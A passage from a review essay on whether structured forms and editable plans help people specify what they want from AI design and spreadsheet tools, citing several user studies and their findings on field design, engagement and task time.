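A form's designers have to decide what its fields are. Park and colleagues' 17 fields reflect what the makers of six commercial tools tell customers to specify, and none is specifically for accessibility. ToMigo's categories come from Americans' descriptions of birthday invitations, although people later used it for many other kinds of design. Hegemann and colleagues call their categories a starting point, and users can add new ones. But as with Luminate's dimensions, users have to think of any missing category themselves, which is what the form was supposed to help with.

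Park and colleagues suspect that their form's categories also push unusual or strongly branded designs towards safer, more conventional choices. Some participants noticed that long descriptions lost nuance when the system divided them among the fields. Others couldn't tell "design style" from "visual mood", though this confusion usually passed after one or two rounds.

### What the extra step costs

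*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) raises the simpler objection that if a model can reliably turn a request straight into a correct result, an extra layer only adds complexity. The argument is good when the user knows what the result should be. But even if the guesthouse owner's countdown worked perfectly, the owner would still need to find out that it was optional.

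People also have to be willing to use the extra layer. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) tested a structured version of ChatGPT in a graduate robotics course. The structure did not change the kinds of prompts students wrote, and 46% of students who had it sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of students who didn't. The researchers read this as disengagement, though some students may have needed fewer prompts.

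In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan they could edit before the agent started. Fourteen praised being able to edit the plan, but only ten changed the first version, and only two edited it directly instead of asking for changes in the chat. Tasks took an average of 10.4 minutes with the plan and 8.8 without it.

People stated more requirements, in more detail, before the agent changed the spreadsheet. But 37% of their new requirements came from the agent's questions and only 7% from the plan. ToMigo and ReComposer also ask questions, and their users praised the questions as well as the boxes. None of these studies included a group that got the questions without the plan, so they don't show how much people gain from having something to edit.
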